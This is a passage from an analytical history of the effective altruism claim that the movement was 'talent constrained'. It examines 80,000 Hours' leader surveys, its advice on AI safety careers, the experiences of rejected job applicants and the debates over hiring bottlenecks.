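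The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours surveyed the forum's invitees again in 2019, and 33 of the 56 replied. Their ratings of talent and funding constraints had changed very little. Among the other constraints they named, a shortage of managers and difficulty absorbing new staff were by far the most common.

### What determines the dollar figure

A leader's answer, like the $640,000 figure for the invented institute's researcher, depends partly on how much the organisation could achieve with extra money. Suppose two institutes would each lose 30 useful results over three years if a researcher left. The first can get one more result for every $15,000 it spends, so its director would want $450,000 to make up for the loss. The second has already funded its best ideas and needs $100,000 for each additional result, so its director would want $3 million. The two researchers are equally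 productive, and the second figure is larger only because the second institute has less productive uses for extra money.

By Todd's 2015 definition, the second institute is more talent constrained. But an engineer who stays at Google rather than joining it can donate to the first institute, where $3 million would buy 200 results. 80,000 Hours accepted in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (May 2019) that this could make the figures very poor evidence about the value of direct work. In theory, leaders should have imagined passing any surplus donations on to somebody who could use them, but 80,000 Hours suspected that many had not.

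Answers from people working on animal welfare and global poverty make the dollar figures even harder to interpret. In 2018, six of them gave median values of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the medians in the main survey. Yet nine of them rated how short their organisations were of talent and funding, and their averages were almost the same as the other leaders', equivalent to 2.6 for talent and 1.6 for funding on the main survey's scale. The sample is too small to prove much, but if the ratings are right, organisations with a similar shortage of people can differ more than tenfold in the dollar value they put on a hire.

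### Quick guesses about a hard question

80,000 Hours used GiveWell to illustrate how a hire could be worth millions of dollars over three years. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee, so someone who made its recommendations a few per cent better could be worth that much. But 80,000 Hours thought most leaders had spent only a couple of minutes on their answers and could easily be wrong. In 2017, many people answering one of the harder questions gave the ratio of one cause's value to another's the wrong way round.

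The wording encouraged high figures because leaders had to imagine losing someone. It is easier to picture a colleague's absence than to think of how the team would adapt or what it might do with an unexpected million dollars. Leaders may also have forgotten that a departure gives the person's manager more time, and they had an interest in believing that they had hired well.

Other biases push the estimates down. A leader who names a very high figure may discourage donors by implying that their money achieves little. Leaders can also easily overlook the chance that a junior employee will become a manager who can train others. 80,000 Hours did not know how far these errors cancelled out, but thought mistakes had probably raised the estimates overall.

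Leaders also differed over whose benefit to count. 80,000 Hours wanted them to consider the whole world, so it specified that the absent employee would not work for anyone else. Some still considered only their own organisation when answering questions about hiring. The difference matters most when a recruit would otherwise do useful work elsewhere. If MIRI hires a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI may gain a great deal while AI safety gains very little.

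80,000 Hours found it somewhat reassuring that the 2018 results resembled those of 2017. The similarity was weak confirmation, because many of the same organisations took part in both years and, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, respondents may have seen the 2017 figures before giving their own.

### Who answered

80,000 Hours tried to include every organisation with full-time staff whose founders strongly identified with effective altruism. The rule excluded the Against Malaria Foundation and most other charities that members of the movement donated to. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the 2017 survey results (2017), Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, who had taken the survey, counted 14 respondents who worked on the movement itself or on choosing between causes, 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. 80,000 Hours replied that its rule picked out a natural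 group, and that the list of organisations showed readers whose opinions they were getting.

Todd later defended the choice of leaders in *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, using the 2019 EA Survey, which anyone in the movement could take. Of the roughly 450 people who gave themselves the highest score for involvement, 48 per cent chose a cause concerned with the long-term future as the most important. The leaders wanted such causes to receive 54 per cent of the movement's resources. Commenters objected that people who disagreed with these priorities might have left or become less involved, in which case those who remained would agree with the leaders.

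This argument is about which causes deserve support, and it bears only indirectly on whether people are scarce. A thousand committed members may share the leaders' priorities without knowing whether MIRI can fill a vacancy. The leaders were more likely to know, but they would also benefit if more candidates applied. Three respondents in each year worked for 80,000 Hours itself.

### Why organisations that prized their staff did not hire faster

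The surveyed organisations together hired only about 30 to 50 people in the year before October 2018, and they sometimes rejected candidates who looked qualified. This was far fewer hires than one would expect if a junior employee was worth $450,000 to an organisation. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) tried to explain the difference, mainly by arguing that leaders had put a value on people who had already succeeded. The organisation had already found these people, trained them and learned to trust them. It would have to do all this again with a new recruit, who might turn out badly.

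Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff. If such a group can absorb only three newcomers a year, it will care very much who they are but still turn away the fourth-best applicant, however good. 80,000 Hours had itself received advice to hire slowly when it went through Y Combinator, a start-up programme.

The cost of management can turn small differences between candidates into large ones. In an example from 80,000 Hours, each recruit takes up $100,000 of management time a year, and three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year. After subtracting the management time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. A director may therefore be very upset if the best candidate leaves and still see no reason to create another post.

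Todd offered a simpler account in the comments on the October post. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million a year and creates $10 million of value. A recruit who adds another $1 million is well worth having, but that is a gain of only 10 per cent, and the directors may have more important things to do than recruit. A commenter who had recruited for another organisation replied that the value of a hire should then be reduced by whatever the directors could have done with their time. An extra hire might then be worth almost nothing, and a candidate who gave up making large donations to take the job could leave the world worse off.

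Todd agreed that candidates should use a lower figure than the survey's. He guessed that a hiring round took a month of senior staff time, worth five months of a junior employee's, which would reduce the three-year value of a junior hire by five months out of 36, or 14 per cent. Taking 14 per cent off the 2018 median leaves about $129,000 a year, practically the same as the engineer's $125,000 donation. The commenter thought the effort of training and building trust should be deducted as well, which would favour staying at Google. Todd expected that leaders had already allowed for continuing management, so he and the commenter disagreed partly about what the leaders' answers included.

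Other leaders' comments suggest that training was the real obstacle for at least some employers. In 2017, one leader thought the difficulty was coming to trust and train people, and doubted there was any shortage of people who could eventually do the work. Another said qualified people did not exist. In 2019, a respondent whose organisation was short of research managers said it could hire more researchers if it could offer them better supervision.

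80,000 Hours gradually withdrew its support for the dollar figures. The staff member who wrote the question had asked about past hires because leaders could judge them more reliably than future ones, but conceded in October 2018 that this was probably a mistake. In its review of that year, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the organisation said it should have been more sceptical and had given too little thought to how much of senior staff's time recruits take up. It did not think this changed its core advice.

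It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the leader a choice. The genie can create a new applicant who is as far ahead of the next-best candidate as the organisation's last recruit seemed to be before being hired, or it can distribute a sum of money to whichever people and organisations the leader names. This version accounts for the next-best applicant, makes the leader choose without knowing how the recruit will turn out, and lets the money go where it is most useful, but it is much harder to answer in two minutes. Despite these doubts, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* again covered the value of different kinds of hire.

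### The answers about AI safety

These surveys mainly covered effective altruist organisations, most of which did not do AI safety research. Judging by their employers, about eight of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at groups that did, such as MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours did not publish the value of past hires by cause, apart from the few extra answers on animals and poverty, so the $3 million median doesn't show what MIRI would have given up to keep a researcher.

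The questions about skills are more useful. Respondents could choose up to six kinds of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need. In 2018, 19 people chose machine learning or AI technical expertise for the movement, behind government and policy expertise (23) and operations (21). Only 11 chose it for their own organisation, compared with 20 for operations, 20 for management and 19 for generalist research. In 2017, 14 people chose machine learning for the movement and 9 chose it for their own organisation.

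This is reasonable evidence that leaders thought technical AI expertise was scarce and becoming scarcer, but not that there were vacancies, since many respondents were judging the needs of organisations they didn't run. The gap between the needs they saw elsewhere and their own was even wider for policy experts, whom only seven people wanted for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the other respondents who wanted these experts had in mind that they would join governments, work at existing policy institutes or found new ones.

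Technical AI expertise was a fairly stable request, but some others changed within a year. Seven of the 16 organisations were looking for web developers in 2016, but a year later nobody listed web development among the movement's needs. Operations received the most votes overall in 2018 and fell to sixth place in 2019. A reader who had retrained for either job because of a survey could have finished just as demand fell.

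Only one question covered the dollar value of people in AI safety. In 2018, 18 respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add to the community someone who could get a particular kind of job. The median was $2.5 million both for someone who could do technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI and for someone who could get a senior AI-related security post in the US government. It was $1.43 million for AI strategy research and $950,000 for research on catastrophic biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The middle 80 per cent of answers for technical safety research ranged from $350,000 to $8.2 million.

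The comparison between jobs is probably more informative than the sums themselves. Respondents may have had very different ideas of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, from funding similar work that year to paying for global health programmes decades later. That uncertainty applies equally to every job on the list, and the typical respondent still valued the technical AI researcher at more than two and a half times the biosecurity researcher. But the respondents leaned towards long-term causes, so their answers also reflect how important they thought AI was.

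The question also considered only people able to get a job at DeepMind, a standard most applicants don't meet. It left out the hardest part of a newcomer's decision, which is judging whether they would meet that standard. If one in ten of the people who train for such work did (an invented figure), the $2.5 million would average $250,000 for each person who tried, before counting the cost of the training.

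Machine-learning skills alone were probably not what AI safety employers lacked most. In 2019, machine learning and AI expertise made up about 7 per cent of the leaders' choices, compared with 12.9 per cent for government and policy and 12.3 per cent for management in the movement as a whole. Researchers writing on the EA Forum compared these needs with the experience of 1,206 members who answered that year's EA Survey. Of these, 103 had at least three years of work or graduate study in machine learning, but only 13 had as much in technical AI safety.

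## 2016–2019: How 80,000 Hours presented AI safety as a career

While 80,000 Hours was asking leaders what a hire was worth, it was also telling readers which jobs to aim for. Its first detailed advice on AI, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines* (2015), came out in December 2015, a month after Todd's article on talent gaps. It drew on staff interviews with leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It reported that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble identifying researchers they wanted to hire than raising money, but that this was recent and money could run short again.

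The claim was only that some employers had difficulty identifying good researchers, which is close to what Gwern had suggested to Naik. This was more careful than saying that AI safety lacks people.

The review was for people who already wanted to do this research. 80,000 Hours said they should care a lot about the problem and enjoy both research and philosophical questions. For technical work, they should also expect to do well in a master's or doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics at a top 20 university. Economists, philosophers and historians could work on strategy and forecasting. 80,000 Hours described a PhD as the natural next step, though some people could skip it. It warned that most academics did not yet respect the subject, but thought that anyone who left the field would have good options in the technology industry. The review's summary did not estimate a reader's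 chance of getting a job.

### The size of the problem

The review left it to other authors to judge whether AI risk was worth working on. 80,000 Hours addressed that question in April 2016, when it announced its first profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* and estimated total research funding at well under $10 million a year. That year it ranked AI first among ten problems. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores implied that AI was over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last.

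In the 2017 version of the profile, Wiblin, the organisation's research director, put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1 and 10 per cent. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem and that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about a hundredth. These figures imply a value for one more researcher. If the risk is *r* and another 100 people would remove a hundredth of it, each of them removes on average

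$$\frac{r \times 0.01}{100}$$

This is a chance of between one in a million and one in 100,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone then alive, about 7.5 billion people, each researcher would save 7,500 to 75,000 lives on average.

The 1 per cent figure for solvability was a guess. When 80,000 Hours explained its scoring system, it gave 1 per cent as an example for a problem on which progress is slow and 10 to 100 per cent for an easy one. It also said that solvability was difficult to score. AI ranked first because the stakes seemed enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. The calculation also assumes that the reader becomes one of the researchers.

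Wiblin told readers that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, and that few people could do it. He suggested it to anyone who could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme. For everyone else, he pointed out that around half the staff of a research organisation do other work, from accounting to event management. He considered earning to give a reasonable choice for people who suited none of these roles, because groups such as MIRI could not get academic grants and still needed donations.

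### Doctorates and shorter routes

In June 2017 Richard Batty wrote 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* for people with a quantitative background. It told them that admission depended almost entirely on showing they could do good research. Ideally they should publish one or two papers before finishing their current degree, and delay graduating if they had not completed at least one. The guide said they also needed strong letters of recommendation and, in the United States, a grade-point average of about 3.6. It listed ways to test one's fit, from the quickest, talking to PhD students, to the longest, a master's degree that included research.

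Batty warned that a doctorate took four to six years on low pay, was notoriously hard on students' mental health, and lost most of its value if they dropped out. The field was also becoming more crowded. About 700 students had enrolled in MIT's introductory machine-learning course, and many departments had received a record number of PhD applications. Graduates who did not go into AI safety could earn to give, since the median machine-learning engineer earned $150,000, but Batty recommended this only as a temporary or backup option. The review contained detailed advice on grades but no estimate of how many applicants got in or how many graduates found work in AI safety.

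Employers were asking for such people. In March 2018 Jan Leike, a researcher at DeepMind, said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that DeepMind's technical safety team was shortest of people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience. This is better evidence than a survey answer about the whole movement's needs, because Leike was describing his own team. But he was describing only one team, and it wanted people who had already finished their training.

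Later that year 80,000 Hours publicised a much quicker route. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got an engineering job at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours contrasted the six weeks with the six years the PhD might have taken, and reported Ziegler's view that many others could do the same. But Ziegler began those six weeks with unusual ability and training, having already got into a PhD programme that most readers could not have got into.

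### Policy and operations

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours called for people to work on AI policy in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts*. Wiblin interviewed Brundage, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who had just written a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy for 80,000 Hours.

The problem profile listed career options in the order readers should try them. Those who were qualified should go straight to a group such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Others should work on nearer issues, such as driverless cars or autonomous weapons, at a think tank or in the military. If they couldn't do that, they should take whatever job would best build their skills, contacts and credibility, and wait for an opening. A researcher in the field advised readers to apply for top roles as soon as possible, with a back-up plan, because some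 people advance very quickly.

A desperate need for experts did not mean there were many vacancies. Wiblin could name only about half a dozen centres likely to do policy research on the long-term questions, and he wasn't sure where in government people would eventually have the most influence. He also warned that clumsy advocates could do more harm than good, for instance by convincing governments that AI would give them a strategic advantage and so encouraging an arms race.

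In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* for people who doubted that they had anything to offer. Todd and Duda (2018) argued that running an organisation well was among the most valuable jobs in the movement. In the 2017 survey, ten respondents had wanted operations staff for their own organisation and ten had wanted administrators or office managers, compared with nine who wanted machine-learning expertise. The survey included no separate valuation of operations staff, so 80,000 Hours asked a couple of managers for one. Kyle Scott, who hired for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million.

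The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Operations management* says that recruiting office managers from ordinary businesses usually fails, except for work such as accounting and legal advice. Operations managers make many small judgements, such as how much legal risk to take over a visa, and 80,000 Hours thought that people who shared the movement's values made them better and stayed longer. Not everyone it interviewed thought shared values mattered so much. If employers insist on them, they are choosing from a few thousand people and causing part of the shortage themselves. The article also called for higher pay and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that fixed university salaries made it hard to compete with business for project managers.

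It advised readers to try a side project or an internship, volunteer at one of the movement's conferences, or spend some time at a start-up with 10 to 100 employees. It gave no odds of getting a job, but it did include encouraging examples. Carrick Flynn flew from the United States on four days' notice to spend three weeks as a temporary office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute. About two years later he was assistant director of its Centre for the Governance of AI. Flynn said his case was unlikely to be typical.

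### Priority paths

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours staff had agreed on a list of these recommendations, which they called "priority paths". *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes them as types of career that staff were especially excited about and that people usually don't consider. Staff based the list on the views of the leaders they surveyed, their own analysis of bottlenecks, and where they could most easily help people enter. The last criterion is sensible for an advisory service, but it means that a job's place on the list didn't depend only on how badly employers needed people.

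80,000 Hours published a page on high-impact career paths, including AI safety research, AI policy and operations management at top organisations, in August 2018. In its review of that year, 80,000 Hours (2019) called its pages on priority problems and priority paths its most important advice. It had also decided that its career guide was too basic for the readers it most wanted, and was preparing a "key ideas" series to replace the guide as its main introduction. It published the "Key ideas" page in October 2019.

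80,000 Hours most wanted to reach the roughly 20 per cent of applicants for advice whom it called "tier 1". A typical one had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read about AI safety and wanted help getting into a graduate programme. The website had 1.6 million visitors in 2018. Most of them had little prospect of entering a priority path, and the useful advice for them was to build career capital or earn to give instead. But 80,000 Hours reported in 2017 that people misunderstood its views on career capital and were choosing options it didn't always agree with, and a year later it had still not updated its writing on the subject.

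### Counting changed plans

80,000 Hours measured its success in "plan changes". It counted a plan change when someone reported changing their career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated each change by how much impact they thought 80,000 Hours had added. The examples below come from an appendix to the 2018 review, in which 80,000 Hours also revised some earlier counts.

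| Rating | Example | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a tenth of one's income | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Similar to a 100, with about ten times the impact | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Michael Page's career change was one of those rated 100. He had been earning to give as a lawyer and stopped because of Todd's article on talent gaps. He became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then advised OpenAI on policy, and later joined a think tank in Washington. Page thought he had moved into direct work about two years earlier than he would have without 80,000 Hours.

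Technical AI safety was the largest focus in 2017. By that December, 80,000 Hours knew of over 15 graduate students aiming for safety research because of its advice. One had published a paper on AI safety and three more were writing one. Of all the people whose changes were rated 10 that year, 40 per cent had already started to have an impact, down from 72 per cent the year before, because so many were now students. Fewer people headed for technical AI research in 2018, after 80,000 Hours raised its standard for recommending that path. In a version of its career review that appeared on the EA Forum in 2021, it counted over 100 people whom it had helped towards AI safety research, several of whom already worked at organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, it now says it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk.

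These totals show that the advice influenced people, but they are much weaker evidence that it helped AI safety, partly because credit is hard to divide. The 80,000 Hours appendix gives the example of Sally, whose career change is worth 50 units. If one group spends 49 hours helping her, another spends one hour, and she needed both, each can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither can claim any.

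A few people also dominated the totals. The one change rated 1,000 supplied about two-fifths of all the points in 2017, and the total fell by 23 per cent in 2018, when there was no comparable change. Failures were much harder to find. 80,000 Hours had recorded only five cases in which it made someone's career less useful, and acknowledged there were probably more. It had no count of readers who retrained on its advice, failed to find work and never told the organisation.

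### From a shortage to a career decision

A shortage of people in AI safety gives a reader reason to work in it only if the shortage is of people like them and will last until they have trained. Taking a job must also add to the work that gets done, rather than replace what someone else would have done. And the gain must be large enough to outweigh the risk of failure and the good they would have done in another career.

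80,000 Hours knew that the first of these conditions was doubtful. The organisation appealed most to people under 30. In its 2018 review, it agreed with critics who said that senior people were often the bigger bottleneck, but it still thought junior recruits valuable enough to justify its work. It also admitted that it might be unable to switch its focus to senior people, because they are less interested in advice on choosing a career.

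When 80,000 Hours announced its 2017 review on the EA Forum, a commenter called Jan asked why it did not measure someone's impact against the next-best candidate, since central effective altruist organisations usually seemed to have several good applicants. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were talent constrained, and that leaders in its survey had valued additional staff highly even after allowing for replaceability. In the operations article, it added that a successful applicant frees the runner-up to do good elsewhere.

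Whether that helps depends on where the runner-up goes. Suppose the successful candidate produces $1 million of value a year and the runner-up would have produced $900,000 in the same post. If the runner-up returns to a job that does nothing for AI safety, the field gains $100,000 a year. If the runner-up instead fills another safety post that would have stayed empty, and produces $800,000 there, the field gains $900,000. The hire is worth nine times as much when the field has unfilled posts as when it has plenty of good applicants. So 80,000 Hours' reply to Jan depended on its evidence of a shortage, most of which was the leaders' quick guesses.

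One can put the remaining conditions together for the engineer at Google who donates $125,000 a year. Let *D* be that donation and *V* the yearly value of the engineer's safety research, after allowing for the runner-up. The engineer trains for *t* years out of the next *T*, donates nothing in that time, and goes back to donating if nobody hires them. Training does more good than staying if the chance *p* of getting the research job satisfies

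$$p > \frac{tD}{(T-t)(V-D)}$$

The engineer needs a chance of about 7 per cent if the doctorate takes five years, the horizon is 15 years and the research is worth $1 million a year, the 2018 median for a senior hire. If the research is worth half as much, they need 17 per cent.

The closest thing to published odds is in the appendix to the 2018 review. People who made plan changes rated 10 often had roughly a 10 per cent chance, or slightly more, of succeeding in an option rated 100. Starting graduate school to work on AI safety was in the same category. If 10 per cent is about right, the engineer should leave Google on the first valuation and stay on the second. Most readers' odds were probably worse, since many people in this category had come through a selective advising service. In September 2017, 225 people applied for advice and 41 received it. 80,000 Hours expected about eight changes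 rated 10 within 18 months, or one for every 28 applicants.

Training time can matter even more. Leaders' answers in 2018 implied that work loses value at 41 per cent a year. If one discounts both the research and the donations at that rate, the engineer needs a chance of nearly 70 per cent to justify the doctorate, even if the research is worth $1 million a year. 80,000 Hours told readers not to rely on that rate, but anyone who thought the need was that urgent should have been wary of a five-year course. Under the same formula, someone who can prepare in six weeks, as Ziegler did, needs a chance of only about 0.1 per cent, so they might as well apply.

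The advice looks best for people who were giving up little. A graduate who would otherwise donate $9,500 a year, the average Hurford had used for people earning to give, needs only about a 0.5% chance of success for the doctorate to be worthwhile on the first, undiscounted valuation. The formula leaves out the lost earnings and disappointment of graduates who fail. Many people could therefore reason correctly that they should try for the same few jobs, and nearly all of them would be turned down.

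## 2018–2020: Rejected applicants and the rewording of the claim

In February 2019 a medical graduate writing under a pseudonym described a year of looking for work in effective altruism. The post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, lists 20 applications, three of which the applicant withdrew, and no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The recorded hours total about 300, including 50 spent applying to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and 32 applying for a job in MacAskill's office. In four cases, the employer paid for some of this time.

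The applicant had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, gone to several conferences and talked to dozens of people, and still thought that the organisations were starved of talent and that getting a job would be easy. By the end, the message seemed to the applicant to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you."

Other people replied with similar stories. A recent graduate of a leading university had made over 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, which had worsened their depression and anxiety. Another commenter got a place at the Future of Humanity Institute after spending at least 220 hours on changing career. They said they could afford this only because they had over $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents.

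Only a few of the 20 positions the medical graduate applied for were in AI safety, and none was for a technical researcher. One commenter said they had waited more than six months for a rejection from an OpenAI fellowship. Another said they had been offered a communications and administration job at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley after two interviews, and thought the job had attracted very few candidates.

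In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented people without jobs, particularly recent graduates who had not yet built skills at work. Applicants were still making much the same complaint in 2026.

### What employers reported

*Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019), published by Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed account of a hiring round. Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts in February 2018, and more than 100 applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. After three remote work tests and an interview, it invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant whose tests were so good that it waived the trial. With five hires in total, fewer than one in 20 of the applicants who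 looked strong on paper can have got a job.

Muehlhauser concluded that the talent pool was strong but that Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. In most cases the hiring staff could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so the organization had no finished examples to show people and few training materials. Muehlhauser thought these could take years to complete.

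Smaller employers were selective too. The Effective Altruism Foundation advertised two jobs in November 2018, received 66 applications within two weeks and hired two people, according to *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, an essay by a reader of 80,000 Hours.

Such ratios show that most applicants will fail, but they are poor evidence of whether an employer is short of staff. A commenter on the EA Forum noted that a Walmart in Washington accepted about 2.6 per cent of applicants. The number of beginners who apply for an operations job hardly matters if the ten best candidates each have 15 years' experience.

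### Todd's nine misconceptions

Todd had already tried to correct the misunderstanding. In November 2018 he listed nine misconceptions about talent gaps for 80,000 Hours, and accepted that the organisation was partly to blame for them. The main one was that a field can be short of talent in general. Todd wrote that problems nearly always need people with specific skills, and that the more specific the need, the harder it is to fill. A talent gap may therefore be evidence that most people can't easily contribute. For AI he named four kinds of people:

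- machine-learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to do work that defines the field
- people who can run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and who understand the long-term issues
- strategy and policy researchers who can do "disentanglement research", which means turning a confused subject into questions that others can work on
- people with the expertise and career capital for influential government jobs who are also dedicated to the issue

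Few new graduates would have matched any of these descriptions.

Todd also distinguished a shortage of skills from several things that people confused with it. Skill bottlenecks are a matter of degree, so donations can still do good in a field that mainly needs researchers. They vary by problem, and raising salaries doesn't always remove them. As that year's survey of leaders had indicated, an organisation can be short of both money and staff or of neither, and it can value its recent hires highly without making recruitment its priority. Some of the jobs were also outside effective altruist nonprofits, in governments, universities and companies, which could take far more people.

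He added that bottlenecks can change quickly. Some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now had so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. This complicates career advice, because employers usually talk about what they need over the next year or so, while someone building career capital has to guess what employers will need in five to 20 years.

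A shortage doesn't make jobs easy to get, either. Todd put the usual acceptance rate at between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times keener to hire than average would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent. But these are the odds for a single application, and a determined person makes many. If each application has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 42 per cent of people who make 17 applications would get nothing. At 15 per cent, only 6 per cent would. The medical graduate's year looks like ordinary bad luck at the lower rate but would be surprising at the higher one. The outcomes were not really independent, because these employers wanted similar things, but Todd's arithmetic explains one rejection much better than a long series of them for a strong candidate.

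Todd kept one general definition, under which an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking it than by earning to give. He conceded in a footnote that this can give odd results. If one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would be equally valuable, the second organisation counts as more talent constrained merely because community organisers earn less elsewhere and so could donate less.

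One reader, commenting on the copy that 80,000 Hours posted on the EA Forum, suggested defining an organisation as talent constrained when it can't fairly easily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. This is closer to what most job-seekers would take the phrase to mean. Under Todd's definition, an employer with 100 excellent applicants could still seem talent constrained if you forgot to ask what the runner-up would have done.

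80,000 Hours added a warning to Todd's 2015 article in April 2019. It wrote that it now thought discussing specific skills was much more useful, and that the page might mislead anyone who did not also read the clarifications. At about the same time, it marked its year-old article on operations as somewhat out of date because the job market had changed.

Some of the confusion arose as people repeated the claim. Raemon (2021), in *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, described how a careful article about talent gaps became the slogan "EA is talent constrained", which many people took to mean that the movement needed anyone who was fairly talented. But 80,000 Hours had encouraged this reading, so the medical graduate had not simply misread the advice. It had told readers that if they got involved in the community and proved their interest and general competence, they had a decent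 chance of finding a role "regardless of your qualifications and experience".

### Other explanations for the bottleneck

*EA is vetting-constrained* (EA person, 2019) argued that the movement was held back by a shortage of people able to judge new projects, not of capable people or money. Its pseudonymous writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly hire the rejected applicants if they had funding, but grantmakers had no time to assess these organisations and so gave to established groups. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not replied.

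In the comments on *EA is vetting-constrained*, grantmakers partly disagreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects to build the movement, said it had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent longer on each. The manager said the fund had supported about a quarter of the applications and about half were clearly too weak, and thought potential founders needed mentors and more active encouragement. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said the easy grants had already been made, and the remaining projects took more work because they often needed help to sharpen a vague idea or find a team. Another commenter thought the scarcest resource was senior experts' time, particularly for AI alignment projects, because grantmakers and junior researchers hesitated to endorse an ambitious proposal without those experts.

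Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, blamed weak coordination. Hundreds of similar people had worked out that the same few jobs were best and were together spending years of work competing for them. Kulveit wanted the movement to divide large problems into smaller ones and find someone for each. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had a long research agenda, and its staff could concentrate on the most important questions while outsiders took on some of the others. 80,000 Hours could teach local organisers to give career advice, instead of advising only a small fraction of the people who wanted it.

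Kulveit quoted Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who had said that the movement could not use large numbers of people the way the charity Teach for America does, by training them all for one standard job. Beckstead did not think the movement needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy or technical AI safety. Hurford replied that earning to give could absorb any number of people. Kulveit doubted that more money would help much until there were better structures for spending it, and asked how many more effective projects would exist if Open Philanthropy had another billion dollars.

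Raemon guessed that management was the biggest bottleneck and mentorship a close second. The best mentors were already busy, and mentoring a newcomer took time away from their own work. People with more free time usually knew less. A commenter objected that plenty of good mentors would help if someone else arranged the introductions.

These explanations overlap, because choosing grants, supervising researchers and dividing up a research agenda all take experienced people's time. 80,000 Hours was in the same position. When a commenter asked why it did not employ more career advisers, Howie Lempel, who worked there, replied that qualified ones were hard to find and that training them took staff away from other work. At least at first, each new recruit therefore used up some of the experienced staff time that was scarcest.

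### How replaceable the best applicant is

Even in a crowded hiring round, one applicant could make a large difference if they are much better than the second-best candidate. Wiblin explored this in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) by simulating randomly drawn applicants in a spreadsheet, and found that the answer depends on how ability is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the top two candidates shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. Income and academic citations are closer to a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. If ability is distributed that way, the gap can grow as more people apply.

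An example with two invented jobs shows why. Each applicant has a score *z*, measured in standard deviations from the average. The top two scores are typically about 1.54 and 1.00 among 10 applicants, 2.51 and 2.15 among 100, and 3.24 and 2.95 among 1,000. In the first job, a person produces 100 + 20*z* units a year, so each extra point adds 20 units. In the second, a person produces 100*e*<sup>*z*</sup> units a year, so each extra point multiplies output by about 2.7.

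| Applicants | First job: best and second | Gap | Second job: best and second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131 and 120 | 11 | 466 and 272 | 194 |
| 100 | 150 and 143 | 7 | 1,230 and 858 | 372 |
| 1,000 | 165 and 159 | 6 | 2,553 and 1,911 | 642 |

In the first job, a larger pool makes the best candidate easier to replace, but in the second, the employer loses over three times as much when the best of 1,000 people turns it down as when the best of ten does. Even so, the runner-up's output rises from 58 to 75 per cent of the best candidate's as the pool grows. The growing gap also depends on ability varying a great deal. Wiblin found that the gap stays constant with a narrower log-normal distribution, with a parameter of 0.4, where each extra point multiplies output by only about 1.5.

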